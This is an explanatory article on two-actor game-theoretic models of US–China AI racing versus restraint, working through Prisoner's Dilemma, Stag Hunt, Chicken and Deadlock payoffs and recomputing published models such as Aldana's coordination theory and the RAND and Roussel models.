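# Two-actor models of AI competition and what they leave out: third parties, repeated play, imperfect information and linked issues

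## What is a two-actor model of AI competition?

A two-actor model of AI competition is a game-theoretic model in which two players choose how to develop artificial intelligence. The players are usually states, most often the United States and China. In the simplest versions, each player chooses between *racing*, which means developing AI at full speed with less safety work, and *restraint*, which means keeping to a slower, safer pace. The prize is normally artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at most tasks, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them.

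A common argument in AI policy has the structure of such a game. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a country stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats that objection as typical. Critics of a ban often grant that both countries might be better off if both stopped, but hold that each still does better by carrying on. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to check whether and under what conditions that is true.

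### Players, choices and payoffs

A game consists of players, a list of choices for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about, such as wealth, military position and the chance of a disaster. Two players with two choices each can produce four outcomes, shown in the table below. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's. Payoffs range from 4 for the outcome a country likes best to 1 for the outcome it likes least.

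| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A player's *best response* is the choice that gives the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player, so A's best response is to race in either case. A choice that is the best response to everything the other player might do is a *dominant strategy*. Racing is dominant for A, and also for B, whose position mirrors A's.

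An *equilibrium* (or Nash equilibrium) is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. We can find one by checking, in each of the table's four cells, whether either country would do better by switching while the other stays put. If both countries show restraint, A would switch to racing and get 4 instead of 3. If only one country races, the other would switch to racing and get 2 instead of 1. If both race, neither would switch, because its payoff would fall from 2 to 1. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, although both countries would get more from mutual restraint (3 instead of 2).

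An equilibrium is a stable outcome, but not necessarily a good or even likely one. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the game does not determine which one they choose.

These games are also *noncooperative*, which the encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* defines as having no enforcement mechanism to make agreements binding on the players. This suits relations between states, because no authority above governments can hold them to their promises. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, starts from this fact and asks why governments sometimes keep their promises anyway. In a noncooperative game, a treaty lasts only if keeping it is an equilibrium.

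### Four games from one table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the traditional names of the four payoffs. A country that races while the other holds back gets the *temptation* payoff, T, and the country that holds back gets the *sucker* payoff, S. Each gets the *reward*, R, if both hold back and the *punishment*, P, if both race. In the table above, T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 1. Oye notes that when the game is played once, the order of these payoffs matters but the distances between them do not. A different order makes a different game, and four orders come up often.

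| Game | Order of payoffs | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | Both hold back; both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | A races and B holds back; B races and A holds back |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race |

("Pure" means that each player settles on one choice instead of leaving it to a coin or a die.)

**The Prisoner's Dilemma** is the game worked through above. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker gave it its name and story. Two prisoners in separate cells each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed than if both did. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models on such games, has a version about autonomous weapons. If both states accept verifiable limits, they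 stay roughly equal, and if both accelerate, they end up in a dangerous and expensive arms race. If only one accelerates, it gains a decisive advantage in the air, and the state that accepted limits gets by far the worst outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that because racing is dominant, the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs, not what its rival wants or plans. Even a country certain of its rival's restraint would race, so in a single round neither trust nor better intelligence would change the outcome.

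The **Stag Hunt** is named after a parable by Rousseau. In Oye's telling, hunters surround a stag, and if they all stay at their posts, they all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes, the deserter eats lightly and the rest go hungry. In the AI version, each country's favourite outcome is mutual restraint, typically because the modeller considers rushed AI too dangerous for winning alone to be worth it.

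In the Stag Hunt, the cell-by-cell check finds two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. A country that switches to racing from mutual restraint drops from its best outcome to its second best, and one that switches to restraint from mutual racing drops from its third best to its worst, so neither has a reason to switch. Cooperation is not guaranteed, because restraint is not dominant and a country that expects the other to race should race. (Oye calls the game Harmony when restraint *is* dominant.) Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to ASI has the structure of a Stag Hunt, call it a trust dilemma. The name fits because each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

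**Chicken** is the game of two drivers heading straight at each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both are badly hurt. In the AI version, the worst outcome for both countries is that both race. Each therefore does best to hold back if it expects its rival to race, and to race if it expects its rival to hold back, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, one country races and the other holds back. When the countries are alike, the payoffs don't determine which one yields. In a third equilibrium, both countries choose at random between racing and holding back, which leaves some chance that both race.

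*GT-HarmBench* associates Chicken with brinkmanship and uses the Prisoner's Dilemma for races to build capabilities. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider Chicken generally unrealistic for AGI. Their model nearly guarantees this conclusion, because one accelerating country is enough to expose both to the full harm of a disaster, and a rival that accelerates in response adds no further danger. Chicken would be harder to dismiss if two reckless programmes were much more dangerous than one.

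**Deadlock** is the least discussed of the four. Each country prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, racing is dominant and mutual racing is the only equilibrium, so an observer could not tell the two games apart from behaviour alone. But two countries in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both be better off under a perfectly enforced treaty against racing, whereas neither country in Deadlock would sign one.

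Anyone who infers a game from the headlines risks choosing the wrong one. Wagner (1983) argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Oye turns this warning into a rule that anyone who sees a conflict should suspect Deadlock, in which the two sides have no common interest in cooperating, before asking why they failed to act on one. For AI, the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* places Deadlock where disaster is very unlikely and the benefit of winning outweighs the harm of losing. A government that held both beliefs would have no interest in a mutual pause.

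### Why two players, and what comes with the choice

Researchers usually model two players because two countries lead in AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the United States and China as the "two primary actors" in every version of the game. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends a symmetric two-player race as standard in economics and consistent with the current contest between the United States and China, but grants that private companies and smaller states may also be competing. Roussel and colleagues point out that few places have the necessary computing power and talent.

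Two-actor models are also convenient because they have few outcomes. If each player has two choices, two players produce four possible outcomes, three produce eight, and ten produce 1,024. Modellers usually treat a whole country as one decision-maker for the same reason. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. Roussel and colleagues, however, admit that a ruling party facing an election every four years may have aims that conflict with its country's long-term interest.

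Four further assumptions usually come along with the number two:

- **No third party.** Nobody outside the pair can develop dangerous AI, or help or hinder those who do.
- **One round.** Each country chooses once, so neither can later reward or punish what the other did.
- **Full information.** Each country knows the rules of the game and the other's payoffs.
- **No other issue on the table.** Neither country can make its conduct on AI depend on the other's conduct over, say, trade.

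These assumptions are logically separate from the number of players. Abraham and colleagues begin with a game that two countries play once, with simultaneous choices and identical information, and then let the same two countries play it over many rounds. Root also moves from a single round to repeated play without adding a player. The assumptions often appear together because each keeps the payoff table small.

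A model with full information can still include uncertainty about the future. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, it is uncertain whether anyone can build ASI at all, but both countries face the same odds and know it. Diplomats worry about other kinds of ignorance. *Incomplete information* is uncertainty about another player's capability, costs or intentions, as when one government does not know how seriously the other takes the risk of disaster. *Imperfect monitoring* means that a player cannot promptly or reliably see what another is doing, as when a government cannot tell whether its rival is keeping to an arms control agreement.

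### When an omission matters

Every model leaves things out. An omission matters only if putting the missing feature back would add an equilibrium, remove one, or change which of the existing equilibria is likely.

The table of racing and restraint can show all three if its numbers now stand for amounts and not just ranks. If outside pressure lowers a country's payoff by 0.5 whenever it races, racing alone yields 3.5 and mutual racing 1.5. Racing is still dominant, so the pressure doesn't change what either country will do. If the reduction is 1.5 but applies only to a country that races against a restrained rival, racing alone yields 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Mutual restraint then becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual racing, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. If the same 1.5 reduction applies to every country that races, mutual racing yields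 only 0.5, less than the 1 from holding back alone, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

For the remaining case, go back to the Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 2.5 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 1 for holding back alone. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will hold back. Then:

- holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

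Holding back is the better choice once *p*, the probability that the other country holds back, exceeds two thirds. This value is the *trust threshold*. If both countries learn that a mutual race is worth 1.5 instead of 2, the threshold falls to one half. The two equilibria stay the same, but a government that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival holding back will now hold back instead of racing.

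Whether an omission matters can therefore depend on the game. In a Stag Hunt with a threshold of two thirds, a hotline that raised A's estimate of *p* from 60 to 70 per cent would switch A from racing to holding back. The same hotline would not change A's choice in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because A races there at any value of *p*.

The test can miss an omitted feature that changes how bad an equilibrium is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides an example. In a single round of its race game, a player gets 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone, which makes the round a Deadlock. Over a whole race, however, unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by the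 probability that they escape that risk. Once the risk passes about 13 per cent, the safe pair is better off. Both players are still tempted to be unsafe in every round, but they now share an interest in avoiding it over the whole race, which the single-round payoffs do not show.

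## How did the two-actor theory of AI coordination work, and what did it admit leaving out?

The payoffs in the tables so far are illustrative. Aldana (2018), in *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, tried to derive payoffs from governments' beliefs about how likely AI is to turn out well or badly and how much they would gain or lose in each case. The Yale Review of International Studies, an undergraduate journal, published the essay in its Acheson Prize issue.

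The two players are the United States and China. Aldana expected governments to end up controlling AI development because of its military uses, and thought these two countries were the most likely to reach advanced AI first. Each can show restraint by keeping to an "AI Coordination Regime", an agreement that sets, monitors and enforces safety standards, or race by developing AI outside it. Both countries expect the regime to produce AI too, but more safely, so restraint doesn't mean halting development.

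### The payoffs, cell by cell

Every payoff is an expected benefit minus an expected harm. A country's expected benefit from a programme is the probability that the programme produces beneficial AI, multiplied by what beneficial AI is worth to that country. Its expected harm is the probability that the programme produces harmful AI, multiplied by how bad harmful AI would be for that country. These probabilities and values are as each country perceives them, so A and B may disagree about them. Payoffs also depend on how the regime would share its benefits, for example by giving 60 per cent to whichever country develops the AI first and 40 per cent to the other.

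- **Both hold back.** Each country gets its share of the regime's expected benefit, minus the expected harm from the regime's AI. Only the benefit is divided. A catastrophe would hit both countries in full.
- **Only A races.** A still gets everything it would have got from the regime. It also gets the whole expected benefit of its own programme, minus the expected harm from that programme. B gets its regime payoff too, but bears the expected harm from A's programme.
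- **Both race.** There is no regime. Each country gets the expected benefit of its own programme, minus the expected harm from both programmes.

Three quantities are enough to write this down. Let *R* be the value of the regime to a country, which is also the reward payoff for mutual restraint. Let *V* be the net value of the country's own separate programme, meaning its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Let *H* be the expected harm from the rival's programme. (*V* and *H* are shorthand for Aldana's longer expressions.) Country A's payoffs are then:

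| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | R | R − H |
| **A races** | R + V | V − H |

By racing, A gains *V* if B holds back and *V* − *R* if B races. Almost all of the model's predictions follow from these two amounts.

### Chicken, recomputed

In Aldana's Chicken example, each country thinks that a programme run by either country alone is equally likely to produce beneficial or harmful AI. Under a coordination regime, the chances are 90% for beneficial AI and 10% for harmful AI. Beneficial AI has a payoff of 10 and harmful AI a payoff of −9, and the countries would split the regime's benefits equally.

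The regime is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6 to each country. A separate programme is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 9 = 0.5 to its owner and lowers the rival's payoff by 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. A country gets 4.1 if it races alone, −0.9 if it holds back alone and −4 if both race. These payoffs match the printed table and are ranked as in a game of Chicken.

Aldana writes that a rational actor in Chicken should expect to cooperate. That is too strong, since each country would rather race if it expected the other to hold back. The claim is closest to true in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each holding back about 86 per cent of the time with these payoffs. Both then race in only 2 per cent of cases, but at least one races in about 26 per cent.

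Chicken arises more easily in Aldana's model than in that of Abraham and colleagues, where a second accelerating country adds no danger. Aldana adds the harm from a second programme to the harm from the first, so a country facing a racing rival has a reason not to join in. The formulas produce Chicken whenever a separate programme has some positive value but the regime is worth more. Aldana nonetheless expected Chicken to be rare because it describes a single instant, whereas countries developing a technology have continuous opportunities to coordinate. But continuing contact can also make Chicken worse. Oye points out that a driver who expects to meet the same opponent again may refuse to swerve now to gain a reputation for not swerving.

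### The example that is not a Stag Hunt

For the Stag Hunt, Aldana makes harmful AI much more costly (17) than beneficial AI is valuable (7). The regime again has a 90 per cent chance of success, but B would receive 70 per cent of its benefits and A only 30 per cent. Both countries rate B's programme at 70 per cent. A rates its own at 50 per cent, and B rates A's at 40. The arithmetic is again right:

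| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.19, 2.71 | −4.91, 2.51 |
| **A races** | −4.81, −7.49 | −10.1, −10.4 |

The Stag Hunt label is wrong, however, because mutual racing would also be an equilibrium in a Stag Hunt. In this game, restraint is the dominant strategy for both countries, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. A gets 0.19 by holding back and −4.81 by racing if B holds back, and −4.91 by holding back and −10.1 by racing if B races. B gets 2.71 by holding back and 2.51 by racing if A holds back, and −7.49 by holding back and −10.4 by racing if A races.

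The mislabelled table is consistent with a mistake in the essay's definition of a Stag Hunt. Aldana states that cooperation is the dominant strategy, but the essay's ranking of the outcomes contradicts this, because a country facing a racing rival gets its second-worst outcome by racing and its worst by holding back. Jervis (1978) wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, which Aldana cites, that each hunter will cooperate only if he thinks the others will.

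The mistake matters for policy. For a Stag Hunt, Aldana sensibly recommends negotiating and persuading the rival of one's peaceful intent before the opportunity passes. But Aldana's numbers define a different game, in which reassurance would change nothing because each country would hold back even if it were certain that the other was racing.

### Why the formulas rarely produce one

In a Stag Hunt, a country loses by racing if its rival shows restraint and gains by racing if its rival races. The first condition requires *V* < 0 and the second requires *V* − *R* > 0. Together they give *R* < *V* < 0, which means that both countries expect even the regime to do them more harm than good.

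This odd requirement comes from the payoff for holding back alone. An actor that holds back while its rival races still gets the full value of the regime, and loses that value if it races too. When *R* is positive, racing is therefore less attractive against a rival that races than against one that holds back, which is the opposite of what a Stag Hunt needs.

The formulas also include no penalty for falling behind. A country whose rival reaches advanced AI first suffers only if the rival's AI turns out to be harmful. Yet Aldana argues elsewhere in the essay that the first country to get there will have a decisive advantage because others will find it so hard to catch up. For the example to be a real Stag Hunt, a penalty for falling behind would have to lower the payoff for holding back alone by more than 5.19 for A and 2.91 for B.

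The same gap affects the payoff for racing alone. In Aldana's Deadlock example, beneficial AI is worth 13, but a lone racer expects a benefit of 4.875 from the regime and 9.1 from its own programme, for a total of 13.975. The total can exceed 13 because the formula counts two separate prizes, although the essay describes a race for one.

### Moving from one game to another

Aldana's most practical proposal is to change the game by changing what governments believe. A Stag Hunt is likely, the essay argues, when the perceived harm of bad AI is much greater than the perceived benefit of good AI, so advocates could concentrate on making elites and the public recognise the risk of catastrophe. We can test this on the Deadlock example. There, each country gives any separate programme a 70 per cent chance of success and the regime 75 per cent, and they split the regime's benefits equally. Aldana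 sets the cost of harmful AI at 7. Raising that number and leaving everything else alone gives the following:

| Perceived cost of harmful AI | Resulting game |
|---|---|
| Below about 12 | Deadlock |
| About 12 to 30 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| About 30 to 84.5 | Stag Hunt |
| Above 84.5 | Restraint is dominant |

The proposal works here, but governments would have to see the harm from harmful AI as more than four times as large as Aldana assumed, and more than twice as large as the benefit from beneficial AI. If that harm is set at 40, the trust threshold is about 43 per cent. Mutual restraint is then worth about −5 and mutual racing about −15, so both outcomes are bad but the regime is less bad.

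In the Chicken example, by contrast, restraint becomes the dominant strategy once the cost of harmful AI rises from 9 to above 10, and no level of cost produces a Stag Hunt. The regime is far safer than a separate programme in this example, but only slightly safer in the Deadlock example. A campaign to raise awareness of the danger could therefore have very different effects, depending on how much safety governments expected an agreement to add.

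Aldana also asks whether dividing the benefits differently could change the game, and the formulas show only a limited effect. The gain from racing against a restrained rival is *V*, which does not depend on the regime's quality or on how its benefits are divided, because a racer still collects its share. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium only if *V* is zero or less. The division can still determine whether a country would prefer a binding treaty to a mutual race. In the Deadlock example, each country would need more than 68 per cent of the regime's benefits to prefer the treaty, so they cannot both prefer it.

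Two of the essay's tables contain errors. In the Deadlock table, B's payoff for mutual restraint is 1.25, but the formula gives 3.125. The game is a Deadlock with either number. The error in the Prisoner's Dilemma table could matter more. B's payoffs there are 9 for racing alone, 0.8 for holding back alone and 2.6 for mutual racing, but the first two numbers imply 3.4 for the third. If 3.4 is right, B prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, which is worth 3.2, and is in a Deadlock. If one of the first two numbers is wrong instead, B is still in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

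### What Aldana left out

The first limit Aldana acknowledged is that the theory assumes two key actors, when another country could enter the competition and complicate efforts to coordinate. Aldana chose two because in 2018 the United States and China had the world's largest economies, published the most AI research and were home to the best-known AI companies. Aldana thought a private company was unlikely to be able to develop advanced AI in secret, because governments were getting better at surveillance.

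Another limitation is that the payoffs are hard to measure. Aldana doubts that even a government could put numbers on its own view of the risks and benefits, but argues that imperfect estimates are still worth having. Those estimates call for some caution, because small errors can change the result. In the Chicken example, raising the loss from harmful AI from 9 to just over 10 is enough to make restraint dominant, and an analyst could easily be wrong by that much.

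The essay then acknowledges that the theory does not fully consider repeated play, degrees of information, or other areas that affect diplomacy, such as economic policy, ideology and political institutions. Some of these factors still enter the argument. Aldana assumes that each country has perfect information about the other's preferences and behaviour, yet describes a racer as pursuing AI covertly. Aldana also sets Chicken aside on the grounds that opportunities to coordinate are continuous, but this is a claim about repeated play, which the model does not include.

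The numbers in the worked examples also leave out the effect of rivalry on safety. Aldana borrows the idea that competitors skimp on precautions from the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, and concludes that harmful AI is most likely when both countries race. But in the examples, A's programme is equally dangerous whether or not B races, so the total danger rises only because there are two programmes.

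### What scholars already knew in 1985

None of the main omissions was new to the study of international relations. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, wrote the concluding essay of the symposium that Oye introduced. They held that three factors explain much of the cooperation and conflict between states:

- mutuality of interest, or how far the players' payoffs favour cooperation
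- the "shadow of the future", or how much the players expect to deal with each other again
- the number of players

Aldana's formulas cover the first in detail and leave out the other two. Axelrod and Keohane added that states play several games at once, on different issues, and that these games may be incompatible. Whether it works to repay cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection depends partly on how the games are linked and partly on the institutions in which governments negotiate. These links and institutions cover much of what Aldana groups under economic policy and political institutions.

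Research on imperfect information was also available. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) examined how governments could slow an arms race despite imperfect intelligence, deliberate misrepresentation, and difficulty interpreting a rival's actions or controlling their own. Aldana draws on the same article for the principle that the right strategy depends on the underlying game.

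Axelrod and Keohane also thought that perceptions always matter and are often decisive. Aldana went beyond a standard payoff table by basing each payoff on a government's own beliefs. But these beliefs are fixed, so nothing one country does or reveals can change what the other thinks.

Aldana defends the omissions on the grounds that a single model covering every factor would probably be neither tractable nor useful, "at least with human hands and minds alone". That is a fair reason not to model everything, but a weaker one for leaving out any particular factor, since a single factor can often be added with a line of arithmetic.

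Suppose the regime sometimes catches a country that races in secret, and a country that is caught loses its share of the regime's benefits. In the Chicken example, the share is worth 4.5 and a country gains only 0.5 by racing against a restrained rival, so a chance of detection above one in nine would make mutual restraint an equilibrium. In the Deadlock example, the share is worth 4.875 and a country gains 7 by racing, so it would race even if it were certain to be caught.

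## What do recent two-actor models predict, and why do they disagree?

Aldana's formulas contain no penalty for falling behind. Abraham and colleagues, whose model RAND published in 2025, put that penalty at the centre. In their one-round version, exactly one of the two countries will be first to develop AGI. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

- *A* is what a country gets for coming first.
- *B* is what it gets for coming second, which is the value of adopting AGI that its rival built.
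- *x* is the chance that a country that holds back still comes first against a rival that races. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance.
- *c* is the shared disaster cost. Both countries pay it in full if either of them races. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

### When the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma

Coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second. Against a restrained rival, a country that races raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*. Multiplying these gives the *acceleration gain*:

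*k* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

If *M* is the average of *A* and *B*, a country's own payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | M | M − k − c |
| **Race** | M + k − c | M − c |

When the rival races, the country bears the disaster cost whether or not it races too, so racing leaves it better off by *k*. When the rival holds back, racing still gains *k* but also causes the full disaster cost, *c*. If *k* is larger than *c*, racing is dominant and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *c* is larger than *k*, mutual restraint is an equilibrium alongside mutual racing, and the game is a Stag Hunt.

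Abraham and colleagues do not calculate how much trust a country needs in the Stag Hunt, but the answer follows from their payoffs. If *p* is again the probability that the rival holds back:

- holding back is worth *M* − (1 − *p*)(*k* + *c*)
- racing is worth *M* + *pk* − *c*

A country that holds back always gives up *k*, and it avoids *c* only if its rival holds back too. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is better on average by *pc* − *k*. The trust threshold, above which holding back is the better choice, is therefore *p* = *k*/*c*.

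### A running example

Suppose that *x* is 0.3, *A* is 10 and *B* is 2. Then *A* − *B* is 8 and *k* is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. These numbers are illustrative, since Abraham and colleagues do not estimate any. The result depends on the disaster cost:

| c | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's Dilemma | none |
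| 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 4 | 2.4 | Stag Hunt | 0.8 |
| 10 | 6 | −2.4 | −4 | −5.6 | Stag Hunt | 0.16 |

When *c* is 2, a government that is 70 per cent sure its rival will hold back will still race. When *c* is 10, it will hold back even if it thinks the odds are five to one that its rival will race. If racing adds a 10 per cent chance of disaster, these values of *c* correspond to disasters that lower a government's payoff by 20 and 100, compared with a difference of 8 between the payoffs from winning and losing.

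The result also depends on how much speed helps, which nobody knows well. With *c* at 2, lowering *x* from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the threshold *k* to 2.4 and produces a Prisoner's Dilemma, while raising *x* to 0.4 halves *k* to 0.8. But *x* cannot fall below zero, so *k* cannot exceed 4, which is half of *A* − *B* in this example. Any disaster cost above 4 therefore gives a Stag Hunt, however much racing helps.

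Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two governments will cooperate only if both believe the danger exceeds the advantage of being first and have some way to verify what the other is doing.

### When one country is ahead

The RAND model treats the two countries as identical. Roussel and colleagues give one of them a lead. Each country chooses between racing to ASI and pausing completely, and the outcome for each is a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe that ruins both. Their model has four main variables:

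- The *capability gap*, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic size.
- The *winner's advantage*, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*.
- The *cost of uncontrolled ASI*, *C*, uses the same scale but can exceed 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than losing.
- *Technological uncertainty*, σ, is meant to represent doubt about whether ASI is possible. In the formulas, however, one country always wins, and σ determines how far a lead or a burst of speed decides which one.

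In Roussel and colleagues' model, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a country wins by racing and no chance if it wins after pausing. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave such a disaster at least a 10 per cent chance.

To find the equilibria, let *q* be the chance that the rival wins if both countries make the same choice. A country will match a rival's pause if

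*C* > (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))*q* − 1

and will pause even if its rival races if

*C* > (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)*q* − 1.

The leader and the laggard have different values of *q*, so they have different thresholds. Four "worlds" result:

- In *Preemption*, both race.
- In *Trust*, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

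The table applies the formulas to a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). In the right-hand column, Δ is 0.2, which gives the leader an 88 per cent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

| Cost of uncontrolled ASI (C) | Countries level | One country well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
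| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

The RAND model does not include subversion. When *C* is 2, pausing while the laggard races lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent. It also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 6, because only the winner's safety matters and the leader would probably still win. The leader therefore prefers to pause. The laggard's chance of winning is only 12 per cent if both pause but 38 per cent if it races against a paused leader, so it races despite the risk.

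When the countries are level, Trust begins at a *C* of about 1.6, and Safe Harmony replaces it at about 8.9. Within that range, the trust threshold falls quickly, from 79 per cent when *C* is 2 to 20 per cent when *C* is 5. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the start of Trust to 0.8. Doubling σ has a similar effect on the start of Trust and a larger one on the start of Safe Harmony, which falls to 2.2, because speed then matters less in deciding the winner.

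These results bear on a dispute about how large a lead the United States needs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and should keep that lead as large as possible. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

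In Roussel and colleagues' model, a lead makes it easier to pause alone but makes a mutual pause harder to sustain. A leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning will pause against a racing rival once *C* exceeds 1.4, whereas a country level with its rival will do so only if *C* exceeds 8.9. But the laggard will match the leader's pause only if *C* exceeds 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two are level. Policies that widen the gap, such as export controls, could therefore make it easier for the United States to pause alone while giving China more reason to race.

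### The case for racing

People who favour racing usually think that winning is worth a great deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out four assumptions behind the view they oppose:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which means enough power to dominate the world.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
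- Some other country is already racing or is likely to.

In the RAND model, a decisive advantage makes *A* − *B* very large, and a rival determined to race makes *p* small. None of the four assumptions concerns *c*. Many supporters of racing accept that AGI is dangerous but hope that technical research will make it safe. They add that this research needs more capable AI, both to study and as a source of labour, so slowing down would improve safety less than it seems.

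*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) leaves disaster out of governments' payoffs. A country's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much the country minds its rival's strength. Slowing down for safety lowers a country's security whatever the rival does, so racing is the dominant strategy. The paper presents this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the formula produces one only if ψ is greater than 1. Suppose a country reaches a capability of 10 by racing and 8 by holding back. If ψ is 2, mutual restraint is worth −8 to each country and mutual racing −10. If ψ is 0.5, they are worth 4 and 5, so both countries prefer mutual racing and the game is Deadlock.

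*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes the losses from ruin and still predicts a race. Its "suicide region" is the range of conditions in which countries race even though they expect a net loss from racing, because coming second would be worse. The same thing happens in the running example when *c* is 10. If both countries race, each gets −4, but neither can do better by stopping alone.

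The two models differ in whether mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. *Strategic Preemption* concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is correct for a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. But in a Stag Hunt, a pause agreement can work without changing any payoff if it makes each government confident enough that the other will comply.

American officials have used both kinds of argument. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to the Associated Press in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). That is a claim about *A* − *B*. David Sacks, one of Trump's top AI advisers, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". This objection fits a Stag Hunt in which *p* is below the threshold, and in that case better verification would answer it.

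### The case for restraint

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that this very assumption makes racing dangerous, for three reasons:

- A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished.
- ASI would have to improve extremely fast to give a decisive advantage, and rapid improvement is when developers are most likely to lose control.
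- Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of ASI would have as much power over their own country as over its enemies.

All three dangers would affect the winner too. In the payoff table, a country gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from mutual racing and 0 from holding back alone. (The printed table makes sense only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell.) The trust threshold is then one in nine, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that even verification that is far from perfect could be enough.

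But an example in the same paper requires far more trust. The United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with national survival would go ahead, and would stop only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back. The example includes the risk of losing control but leaves out war and the collapse of democratic checks. If those dangers raised the total risk of building ASI above 20 per cent, the United States would stop.

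A decisive advantage increases *k* as well as *c*, which is a problem for this argument. If it doubled both, the trust threshold would not change. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore works only if the cost of disaster grows faster than the value of winning. That is plausible if the likely disasters would destroy the winner, but they build it into the payoff table as an assumption.

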